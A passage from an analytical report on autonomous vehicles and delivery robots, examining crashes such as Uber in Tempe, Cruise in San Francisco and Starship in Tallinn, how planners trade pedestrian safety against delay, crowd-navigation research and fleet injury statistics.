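Removing the delay would have helped, but the limit on how suddenly the car could brake also mattered. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which Uber's design switched off whenever the automated driving system was in control. Assuming the sensors worked perfectly, the simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

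This is the clearest case here of engineers accepting more danger to people in exchange for smoother driving. In Uber's defence, needless braking is itself dangerous, because the car behind may not stop in time. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB didn't attribute these crashes to false alarms, but they are a reason an engineer would worry about sudden stops.

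Uber also relied on the employee to brake during that second. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. A driverless delivery van with the same delay would have nobody aboard to brake.

There is less evidence that commercial pressure led to the setting. Streetsblog (2018) summarised press reports that Uber had made its braking less sensitive to unidentified objects and was rushing to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of that year. The claim about sensitivity came from two unnamed people at Uber. The NTSB's report confirms that Uber was concerned about false alarms, but its statement of probable cause doesn't mention a launch deadline.

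Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 40 km/h. By then it had removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash and quadrupled the jerk limit. It reported no increase in false alarms at this lower speed, which suggests the delay was not the only way to control them. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the programme to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles.

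### Speed outside a school

A car can be going too fast even if it brakes as soon as it detects someone. On 23 January 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, hit a nine-year-old girl during morning drop-off at a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph (40 km/h). It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

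Waymo claims that the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child. It also claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The 14 mph figure comes from the company's own peer-reviewed model of a driver "in this same situation", so the comparison appears to start the car and the modeled driver at the same speed. It tests how quickly each reacts, but doesn't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly outside a school.

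A small difference in speed might have been enough. For a given braking rate, the distance a vehicle needs depends on the change in the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

and stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. The car would also have covered slightly less ground before its brakes acted. The collision happened about 12 m beyond the end of a school zone with a 15 mph limit, and driving at 15 instead of 17 costs less than two seconds per 100 m.

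This is easy to calculate in hindsight. If the child had come out slightly closer to the car, the safe speed would have been lower still, and if a child could appear at any distance, the only safe speed is zero. The calculation also relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed, which the NTSB hasn't confirmed in its preliminary account.

The car was travelling well below the legal limit, so there is no sign that Waymo had programmed it to hurry. But its planner set a speed just outside a school that was too high to stop for a child running out between two cars. Under the formula in the previous section, a van passing two metres from a hidden child who might run at 10 km/h could travel at only 10 km/h. Whether 27 km/h was reasonable depends on what the software could detect and how it estimated the chance of a child appearing. The NTSB is still investigating and hasn't determined a probable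 cause.

### A stop that became a manoeuvre in San Francisco

In Tempe and Santa Monica, the main issue is what the vehicle did before the impact. In San Francisco, a vehicle caused further injuries after it had stopped.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that it then started to pull over with her pinned beneath it and dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

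Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's findings. Before the first collision, the software had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her. After the taxi hit her, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors behind the decision to continue: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her, and got the taxi's position wrong.

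The taxi therefore moved because of a perception error. But engineers had also decided what it should do after a side impact and how high the software's confidence had to be before the taxi moved. The software had tracked a woman immediately before the collision and then lost track of her. A more cautious rule would have kept the taxi still until someone found her. The taxi was pulling over, which interrupts a trip, so the case is evidence of a preference for keeping the traffic lane clear rather than of pressure to finish the trip.

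Independent evidence is limited. Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, had both Cruise and GM as clients. Its report barely covered Cruise's dealings with GM. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash using that report and Exponent's, which Cruise published with redactions, so his analysis doesn't independently confirm their facts. But Exponent's findings were damaging to the company that paid for them, so Exponent is less likely to have invented the errors.

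California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one reason the state's motor vehicle department gave was that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

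A collision in Dallas on 7 August 2026 began in a similar way, when an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road and threw him about nine metres into the path of an empty Waymo car in the opposite lane. He died in hospital. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that police said in a preliminary account that the Waymo car hit him after he fell, while Waymo says he struck the left rear of its car.

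*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) gives Waymo's figures for the crash. The car was travelling at 39 km/h when it detected a man about 46 m ahead, entering the road from the far side. Its software predicted that he might cross into its lane, and the car slowed to about 8 km/h before contact, then stopped immediately. Police said nobody was at fault.

If the car slowed over the full 46 m, it needed to brake only gently, at about 1.2 m/s². It could do so because the software responded early to a possible crossing, whereas the software in Tempe didn't account for a person crossing there. But the man reportedly hit the rear of the car, so the case doesn't show whether Waymo's software would detect someone underneath it.

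### Stopping in place or clearing the lane

After a collision, a stationary vehicle can block traffic and cause another crash. Moving it can drag or crush a person its sensors can't detect. A simple calculation shows how confident the software should be that no one is in the way before it moves the vehicle.

Suppose that the vehicle would block a lane long enough to delay 200 people by two minutes each. At $30 an hour, this costs $200. Suppose also that moving would have a 10% chance of killing anyone who was underneath. With the official US value of $11.6 million for preventing a death, moving is worthwhile only if the chance that someone is there is less than

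$200 / (0.1 × $11,600,000) ≈ 1 in 5,800

After hitting a person, a vehicle can't reach that level of confidence without checking, though it might after scraping a parked car on an empty street. The calculation leaves out nonfatal injuries, which would make the threshold stricter, and the risk of a second crash, which would make it looser.

A car can also hurt someone by staying still. In November 2025, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, according to a federal incident report cited by KQED. The car stayed there until emergency workers lifted one side of it, and the passenger went to hospital with moderate injuries. Waymo said he had opened the door while the car was moving at 35 mph and tried to get out before it stopped. Driving off might have freed him sooner or made the injury worse, and the software would have had trouble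 predicting which.

Blocking the road can also delay help for other people. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that an empty Waymo was in the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, and a deputy constable had to drive it away. He could do this because the car had a steering wheel. Many of the Chinese delivery vans have no cab, so an emergency worker would need another way to move them. Someone can lift a 35 kg sidewalk robot, perhaps with help.

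The sequence in Santa Monica is a reasonable model for a road vehicle. The car stopped in its lane, and a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services. The girl had walked to the side of the road by the time the employee directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. A remote operator therefore had time to check the decision to move the car.

But remote operators also make mistakes. Eleven days earlier in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and prompted a remote employee to say whether the bus's signals were on. The employee wrongly answered "No", which set the car moving again, and it passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). No crash followed, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. If an operator's answer decides whether a vehicle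 moves after a collision, the operator needs a view of the ground around and beneath it, and a way to answer "I can't tell" that keeps the vehicle still.

### Delivery robots and vans

Reliable evidence about delivery machines is much scarcer. The most serious claim by a person on foot concerns a Starship robot at Arizona State University. On 22 September 2023, the robot crossed in front of a 73-year-old parking attendant. As she tried to walk behind it, it allegedly reversed into her lower leg and knocked her over. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* reported that she sued Starship and an unnamed remote operator in 2026, alleging "severe, debilitating and permanent injuries".

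The police report, which 404 Media obtained and quoted in *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, supports part of this. It describes the robot abruptly changing direction and running into her, then starting to drive away before reversing towards her as she lay on the ground. The article also reports that a Starship employee wanted to offer her insurance details and promotional codes. In *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026), the allegation becomes that the robot rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up, but the quoted passage of the police report describes it only heading towards her a second time, not hitting her again.

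The evidence here does not establish why the robot reversed. The lawsuit leaves open whether the operator failed to intervene or steered the robot backwards, and it also alleges that the software and sensors were at fault. The robot might have been trying to reach its destination faster. It might equally have been backing away from someone in front, in which case it hit the person behind while following a rule meant to give people more room. A court would need the robot's data and the operator's commands to determine which happened.

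A cyclist's claim against Uber and Avride, whose sidewalk robots have delivered Uber Eats orders in Jersey City, is also unproven. Proof that a robot caused an injury wouldn't by itself show that its planning software had put speed ahead of safety.

At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot working for the delivery company Bolt in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a crossing on a red light in front of a city bus. The driver braked hard, and the bus hit the robot. Up to nine passengers were hurt as they fell or came out of their seats, according to the city transport company's account, which Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) describes along with the company's videos. The injuries may have been fairly minor. ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* reports that, according to a board member of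 the transport company, no passenger asked for an ambulance and one complained later about their health.

Starship mostly blamed the robot's perception. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. He said that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position and that its light sensor hadn't worked properly. He also said that the lack of approaching vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision to cross.

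That last remark may matter more than the billboard, because it suggests that the software treated an apparently empty road as a reason to go, perhaps when it couldn't confirm the signal. Always waiting for a confirmed green light would make a robot slower, and it might wait a long time at a junction with confusing lights. If Starship's logs show that the robot crossed without confirming the signal, this would be a case of accepting risk to avoid delay. If the software had classified the light as green with high confidence, it misidentified the signal. Starship and the police were still investigating when these accounts appeared.

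Some planners also measure harm in a way that would miss these injuries. Under the Munich formula, a 35 kg robot that hits a 12-tonne bus changes the bus's speed by about 0.3% of the closing speed, so the predicted harm to the passengers is close to zero. But these passengers were hurt because the driver braked to avoid the robot. A planner for sidewalk robots therefore has to count the danger of making other people brake or swerve, as well as the danger of hitting them.

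The two companies disagree about what happened next. The transport company said that the robot "fled" before the police came. Aaviksoo said that the robot contacted Starship's support team, which moved it off the road, and that it waited by the kerb for about ten minutes. By his account, the bus had left and the team saw no emergency vehicles. If he is right, a person decided to clear the lane, which was probably safer than leaving a small robot in the middle of a dark junction. The transport company said that the bus driver had asked the passengers whether anyone needed help, but Aaviksoo's account mentions no attempt by Starship to find out whether anyone was hurt. He also said that monitoring several thousand robots constantly would be neither physically possible nor economically sustainable, so the support team may know little about a collision beyond what the robot reports.

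Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction during the investigation and promised software updates, according to iXBT's *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026). An earlier collision suggests that predicting how buses move is a separate problem. In April 2020, a delivery robot in another part of Tallinn waited on the sidewalk while a bus turned right, then set off and hit the bus's wheel before the bus had finished turning. Nobody was hurt, according to Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?*, which relied largely on the driver's account. The robot had responded to the bus by waiting, but it moved too soon. It may have mispredicted where the back of the bus would go, or a rule may have let it start too early.

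Delivery robots in Chicago and Valence have also broken the glass of bus shelters, with no reported injuries, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026). The summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, attributes the crashes to navigation failures. Glass is hard for both cameras and lidar to detect, so the simplest explanation is that the robots didn't detect it.

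Videos of Chinese delivery vans driving on through obstacles don't show how the vans' planning software weighs delay against danger to people. A genuine video can establish that a van kept moving after it met something in the road, but not whether the software detected the obstacle and continued anyway, mistook it for something harmless or missed it entirely. The location and the company may also be uncertain when a clip has passed through several accounts. The clips are still a good reason for a regulator to ask for the vans' logs.

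### How strong the evidence is

The table groups the cases by what went wrong. The last column rates only the evidence that progress, smoothness or a clear lane came ahead of safety. That evidence can be weak even when the injury is certain.

| What went wrong | Case | Harm to people | Evidence that safety came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software held back emergency braking | Uber, Tempe, 2018 | One death | Strong. A federal investigation documented the delay, and Uber gave false alarms as the reason. |
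| The car moved after a collision | Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Severe injuries | Moderate. The car cleared the lane without confirming where the woman was, but it had misread the collision. |
| The car couldn't stop for a hidden child | Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Minor injuries | Weak so far. The car was below the speed limit, and the investigation is open. |
| The robot crossed on red | Starship, Tallinn, 2026 | Up to nine bus passengers hurt | Weak so far. The company mostly blames perception, but an empty road may have influenced the decision. |
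| The robot reversed into a worker | Starship, Arizona State University, 2023 | Injuries, with their severity alleged in a lawsuit | Not established. Neither the software's reason nor the operator's role is known. |
| A remote employee gave a wrong answer | Waymo, Austin, 2026 | None | Weak. The car stopped and asked before it passed the bus. |
| Robots hit glass shelters | Chicago and Valence | None reported | None. A failure to detect the glass would explain it. |
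| Vans drove on through obstacles | Videos from China | Not established | Unclear without the vans' data. |

The table omits the Dallas collision of August 2026 because, according to Waymo, its car slowed early and stopped at once. It also omits the Jersey City claim because what went wrong is still disputed.

The push to keep moving has hurt people in at least one case, which involved a test car from 2018 with a person at the wheel. That is the only case with strong evidence, and these cases don't establish that delivery fleets now in service have hurt people for the same reason.

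They also can't show how often these failures happen. People usually hear about a crash because someone was hurt, filmed it or sued. When a robot makes a pedestrian jump aside, there may be no record of it. An official at Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR News that its database contained no accidents in which delivery robots had caused casualties, but added that some might not have been reported to the police.

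Even a count of successful trips at one junction is of limited help in estimating how often the robots fail. Aaviksoo said that robots had already passed the Tallinn junction more than 4,000 times without trouble, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). With one failure in about 4,000 passes, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 700. The junction is also a poor sample of all those the robots cross, because people are discussing it only because a robot failed there. Data from whole fleets provide a better basis for injury rates.

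The cases are also likely to exclude crashes that result from the everyday tradeoff between speed and risk. An investigator can find a one-second braking delay in the software because it is a distinct rule, but there may be no such rule to find when a planner passes parked cars slightly too fast. If a van travelling at a legal 45 km/h hits a child who runs out, the police may well record that the child ran into the road, even if the van would have stopped in time at 30 km/h. Each crash would look like bad luck, and only a comparison across many vehicles and speeds could show that the planner's settings caused some of them.

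## Whether a vehicle that always gives way can still deliver

A company could refuse to trade pedestrians' safety for speed by having its vehicles always give way to people on foot. Critics say such a vehicle would often get stuck, either because its planner can't find a safe path through a crowd or because pedestrians would learn that they can walk in front of it. If the critics are right, a delivery vehicle sometimes has to push forward to reach its destination.

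### Why robots freeze in crowds

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem that Geisslinger and colleagues warned about. When a crowd makes the surroundings complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops, although a safe path usually exists.

Part of the cause is that predictions of where people will be become less certain further into the future. Suppose the possible error in each person's predicted position grows by half a metre per second. Four seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a circle four metres across, so two people walking three metres apart are enough to block a corridor six metres wide.

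*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that robots would freeze even if they could predict each person's path perfectly. One example is a group walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. The robot can predict where each person will go, but there is no gap between them, so it has to go around the whole group even if they would let it through. In one test, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

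The planner wrongly treats people as moving obstacles whose paths don't depend on what the robot does. In a real crowd, everyone adjusts a little. If the robot needs a gap of 1.2 m and two people are walking 80 cm apart, each only has to move over 20 cm.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, therefore predict the robot's path and everybody else's together. Their method starts with the probability of each path on its own. It then multiplies these probabilities by a factor for every pair, counting the robot as one of the crowd, at every moment:

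factor = 1 − α × e^(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. With α at 0.99 and 2h² at 0.5, the factor is 0.87 when they are a metre apart and 0.34 at 20 cm. This makes near-collisions improbable, while combinations of paths in which everyone moves aside slightly keep most of their probability. The planner picks the most probable combination and the robot takes the first step of its own path. The planner then repeats the calculation.

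In one experiment, a robot had to travel six metres through a lunchtime crowd in a university cafeteria. It completed 488 runs over about three months, using several planners and, for comparison, a person steering by remote control. With nearly one person per square metre, the best of the planners that expected people to make room did about as well as the human operators. A planner that didn't expect this behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Expecting people to make room was therefore safer as well as more practical, probably because a robot that doesn't expect it makes large, sudden detours.

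The test conditions were favourable. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and a researcher stayed within a few metres of the robot to stop it in an emergency. The researcher's presence probably affected how people moved. People also had to notice the robot. The first version had a camera about 90 cm off the ground, and diners hardly saw it once the crowd was denser than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers therefore gave the robot a roughly human-shaped torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

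A planner like this relies on other people to move, so it doesn't always give way. If its prediction is wrong, someone who can't see the robot or step aside quickly bears the risk. *Frozone* (2020) describes a more deferential method, which identifies where the robot could freeze and obstruct people, then steers it away. The robot froze less often than with the comparison methods, but the paper concludes that a robot can't avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate.

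### The game of chicken at the kerb

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) argues that people will have little reason to cooperate with driverless cars. He compares crossing the street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. On most streets today the pedestrian backs down, even with the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver may be drunk or distracted.

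This table gives hypothetical losses for one encounter, in seconds of delay or the equivalent. The pedestrian's loss comes first and the vehicle operator's second.

| | Vehicle keeps going | Vehicle gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 10,000 and 1,000 | 0 and 5 |
| Pedestrian waits | 5 and 0 | 10 and 10 |

If the vehicle keeps going, the pedestrian does better by waiting. If it gives way, they do better by stepping out, since otherwise each stands waiting for the other. What the pedestrian does therefore depends on p, the chance that the vehicle won't stop. Stepping out costs them less on average if

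10,000 × p < 5 × p + 10 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be below about 1 in 1,000. A pedestrian who thinks that one driver in a hundred won't stop will wait. If the vehicle is certain to stop, p is zero. Stepping out then costs nothing and waiting costs ten seconds, so a pedestrian who knows this and wants to cross will step out every time.

An operator can't fix this with an empty threat, because p changes only if pedestrians believe the vehicle might really hit them. In this example, the vehicle would have to be dangerous in at least one encounter in 1,000, which no regulator should accept. Millard-Ball mentions other ways to keep traffic moving, such as fences along the sidewalk, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. He also suggests the opposite approach of giving pedestrians more of the street and moving drop-offs to the edge of busy commercial districts.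 The city may want a street where vans drive slowly behind pedestrians, even though this is bad for the delivery company.

His argument assumes that the vehicle has room to stop. A van doing 45 km/h will still hit somebody who steps out 12 m ahead, even if it is programmed to give way. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that the argument also depends on people being able to tell which cars are driving themselves. While most cars have human drivers, a cautious pedestrian will wait to be sure. This uncertainty does little to stop people stepping out in front of a delivery van, because a van with no cab is easy to recognise as driverless. Pedestrians have even less reason to give way to a sidewalk robot, since they have little to fear from a 35 kg machine moving at walking pace.

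### How long the van would wait

Suppose that pedestrians cross a van's path at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and none of them ever lets it through. If the van needs T seconds with nobody crossing, its average wait is

wait = (e^(λT) − λT − 1) / λ

*Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Gehrke, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports pedestrian counts from ten places on the Northern Arizona University campus, which give some realistic rates. The table assumes the van needs a six-second gap between pedestrians and that everyone counted was crossing in front of it.

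| Pedestrians in 15 minutes | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 18, the average at the quietest site | 0.4 seconds |
| 244, the average at the busiest site | 9 seconds |
| 500, for comparison | 43 seconds |
| 938, the busiest quarter of an hour | 8 minutes |

Real waits would probably be shorter, because people walk in groups and leave longer gaps between groups. But the wait grows much faster than the number of pedestrians. At the busiest site's average pedestrian flow, a van that always gives way waits a few seconds. In the busiest quarter of an hour, it waits about eight minutes at a single crossing. If one pedestrian in ten stopped for the van, and the others held back while it passed, that wait would fall to about ten seconds.

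### What pedestrians have done so far

In practice, people don't seem to exploit cautious vehicles nearly as much as the game predicts, although few researchers have studied this. In *Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians*, Avignone, Bassani and colleagues filmed 33 encounters between pedestrians and a driverless shuttle, and 135 between pedestrians and human-driven vehicles, at a crosswalk without traffic lights near an Italian hospital. For each, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two would take to collide if both kept their speed and direction. They called an encounter a serious conflict if this fell below 1.5 seconds.

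The shuttle gave way in every encounter and had no serious conflicts. Human drivers failed to give way in 20% of encounters, and their shortest time to collision was 0.33 seconds. However, the overall difference in times to collision between the shuttle and human drivers wasn't statistically significant. With only 33 encounters, the shuttle could have had no serious conflicts by chance even if its true rate were as high as 9%.

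Pedestrians paused for more than a second in 12% of encounters with the shuttle, compared with 24% for human-driven vehicles. This fits the prediction that people will cross more confidently in front of driverless vehicles. But these people were at a crosswalk, where crossing without hesitation hardly counts as exploiting the shuttle. Avignone and colleagues also note that the shuttle waited until the crosswalk was completely clear, which could slow traffic.

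*Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (Del Re, Certad and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Linz, Austria, in which ten people walked back and forth across a robot's route in a pedestrian area. A remote operator kept the robot to a fixed track, like a tram. The participants answered trivia questions on their phones as they walked, sometimes wearing headphones. Without a warning, they stopped for the robot in 3 of 87 encounters. With a warning from the robot, the phone or both, they stopped in 15 of 82.

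Nearly everyone walked in front of the robot, and a warning led only some of them to wait. The researchers had distracted the participants on purpose, so this doesn't show that people take advantage of a cautious machine. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and there were only ten of them, too few to represent a city.

The Arizona study is more useful for deliveries because Gehrke and colleagues filmed Starship robots at work among students. They measured post-encroachment time, the interval between one party leaving the spot where their paths cross and the other arriving there. In 187 hours of video, they found 201 encounters with an interval of five seconds or less. Forty encounters with pedestrians or cyclists had an interval of 1.5 seconds or less, which they classed as dangerous. In 12 of these, the interval was zero, meaning that the robot touched the person or was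 directly beneath part of the person's body.

In their counts, pedestrians made room for the robots by swerving, stopping or changing speed in 113 of 169 encounters. Even when pedestrians reached the shared spot first, they swerved in 54 of 74 encounters. The robots are less than 60 cm high, lower than the camera on the cafeteria robot that diners overlooked, so some pedestrians may have swerved late because they saw the robot late.

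The researchers removed every encounter that a person had started on purpose. That was reasonable in a study of accidental conflicts, but it means the figures leave out the behaviour Millard-Ball predicts, which is stepping in front of a robot to make it stop.

There is therefore little field evidence that pedestrians exploit these vehicles, and much of the press coverage repeats his model. Exploitation could still become common as people get used to the vehicles. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points out that residents of Rome cross its streets calmly while tourists hesitate, because residents know how local drivers behave. Someone who passes the same delivery van every day will also learn how it behaves.

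### When stopping does harm

Where a robot stops determines whether people can get past it. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide is on a sidewalk 1.8 m wide, the narrowest in Tan and Guan's simulation of delivery robots. If it stops in the middle to let somebody pass, it leaves 60 cm on each side. A wheelchair user needs about 90 cm, so they have to wait, turn back or go into the road. If the robot stops against one edge, it leaves 1.2 m and they can get by. A rule that only required the robot to stop for people would allow either stop.

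Warning sounds don't solve this either. Gehrke and colleagues note that Starship's robots chirp when close to someone, which may be too late for a wheelchair user moving faster than walking pace.

On the road, the worst case is a van in the way of an ambulance. Suppose each of 30,000 vans blocks a lane for two minutes once a day because its planner can't find a safe path, and an ambulance uses any given street twice a day. The chance that an ambulance arrives during a particular stop is about 1 in 360, but the fleet would be in an ambulance's way about 80 times a day. Many of the ambulances could drive around the van, but not those on narrow streets with parked cars.

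An empty Waymo blocked crews after the Dallas explosion. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator sent a letter about driverless cars obstructing first responders. Delivery vans in the same position would obstruct them too.

Blocking an ambulance endangers people, and a planner that counts it only as delayed traffic will give it far too little weight. This could happen under rulebooks that rank traffic flow last. The remedy is to rank a clear path for emergency vehicles and wheelchair users alongside the other safety rules. Halder and colleagues' simulated car moved aside for an ambulance, so a planner can make way if someone writes the rule.

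### What prediction, signals and routing can fix

Much of the delay comes from vehicles waiting for people who don't intend to cross. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, tested how much of it a vehicle can avoid by taking account of people's intentions. About 25 adults walked across a room in front of a projected street while a tracker at the waist recorded their movements. Each held a joystick to show how strongly they intended to cross. They met three simulated vehicles:

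- A cautious one stopped for anyone close to the road, waited for a set time and then moved off slowly.
- A rule-based one also considered whether the person intended to cross.
- A predictive one calculated how the person would respond to its own speed.

The researchers measured how long each encounter lasted when participants hesitated at the roadside, then either crossed first or let the vehicle go.

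| Vehicle | Person hesitates, then crosses first | Person hesitates, then lets the vehicle go | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 28.5 s | 29.7 s | 5 |
| Rule-based | 18.9 s | 16.1 s | 14 |
| Predictive | 27.5 s | 17.2 s | 5 |

When the person wanted the vehicle to go first, the vehicle saved about 13 seconds by knowing this. When the person wanted to cross, the predictive vehicle saved only one second on average, because a few encounters dragged on when someone hesitated halfway and the vehicle kept adjusting its speed. The simple rules did at least as well as the elaborate model, and most participants preferred them.

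The faster vehicles also left smaller safety margins. The average time to collision was about 8 seconds for both, compared with more than 40 for the cautious one. That gap is misleading, since the formula treats a stationary vehicle as moving at 0.05 m/s, and a vehicle standing five metres from someone therefore scores 100 seconds. But some of the loss is probably real. To end a standoff, the predictive vehicle gradually discounts the person's intention to cross:

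intention after t seconds = starting intention × 0.9^(K × t)

K sets how quickly the vehicle lowers its estimate of a waiting person's intention to cross. With K at 1, the estimate falls to 35% of its starting value after ten seconds. The planner reduces the weight on safety and the minimum distance in proportion, until the person enters the crossing area and both return to their full values. This is a sensible way to get past somebody chatting at the kerb, but a person who needs longer to decide, perhaps because they are old or can't see well, also faces a less cautious vehicle.

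The joystick made the task easier than it would be on a street, where the software has to infer a pedestrian's intention from posture and movement. The 13 seconds are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a van would save today.

Signals from the vehicle have mixed effects. Some participants in the simulator weren't sure that the vehicle had recognised them, and a light confirming that it had would probably shorten the hesitation on both sides. But anyone who wanted to cross would also know from the light that stepping out was safe, which lowers p in the game of chicken. A signal that the van is about to go is useful for people who don't mind waiting, but everyone else can ignore it because the van always gives way.

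Routing looks more promising, and delivery companies have more freedom here than taxi companies do, because they have no passengers to object to a detour. Two of the Arizona sites had paths about 21 feet (6.4 m) wide and around five robots every 15 minutes. The site with three intersecting paths had 55 encounters with pedestrians, while the site with no intersecting paths had three. The first site had about 50% more pedestrians, which can't explain an 18-fold difference, although the cameras didn't cover equal areas. Gehrke and colleagues recommend routes that run alongside pedestrian traffic and avoid busy crossings and narrow sidewalks.

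Timing helps for the same reason. In the waiting-time table, a van that arrives in the busiest quarter of an hour waits eight minutes, while at the site's average rate it waits nine seconds. A parcel van can come back later, but people want lunch at about the time the paths are full, so a robot carrying it can't wait for them to clear. The company could ask customers to meet the robot at the edge of the crowd, or accept that the service doesn't suit some places at noon.

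For most parcel deliveries, then, a van could give way to every pedestrian it detects and still arrive only slightly late, provided that it stops where others can get past. Delivery and safety still conflict mainly when the van carries hot food through crowded places, or when it can't detect someone. Predicting intentions and signalling don't help when a child is hidden behind a parked car, so the van still has to slow down beside parked cars and loses four seconds every 100 metres.

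## What fleet records show about the balance

A city official may be able to judge the balance from injury records, without knowing how a van's planner weighs a four-second delay against the chance of a hidden child. If the vans hurt fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, the company has arguably struck an acceptable balance, whichever of the three approaches its engineers chose. Cities already accept the risk from human drivers, and pedestrians are better off if less dangerous vans replace those drivers. Injury counts also include harm from failures that no weight or rule describes, such as a sensor missing someone in the dark.

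Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices (GHSA), makes a similar argument about driverless cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he says people demand that the cars be flawless but quietly accept the record of human drivers. According to Smart Cities Dive, he wants people to judge the cars by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video. One crash is poor evidence about a crash rate, but investigating it can uncover a dangerous setting, as it did in Tempe.

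### What driverless cars have done

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured a pedestrian and estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance, a reduction of about 93%. It gives no confidence interval for pedestrians. If we treat the estimate of 93 crashes as exact, the standard method for rare events gives a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97% for the reduction.

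The human figure comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human crash count because a federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human figure would be about 63 crashes and the reduction would be 89%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so a crash that injures a pedestrian is included even if the car was blameless under RSS.

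Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, but the latest paper, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. The count of seven is therefore Waymo's own figure, though the company publishes the data needed to check it.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides a partly independent check. Companies have to report many trivial bumps that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They had to rely on Waymo for its mileage.

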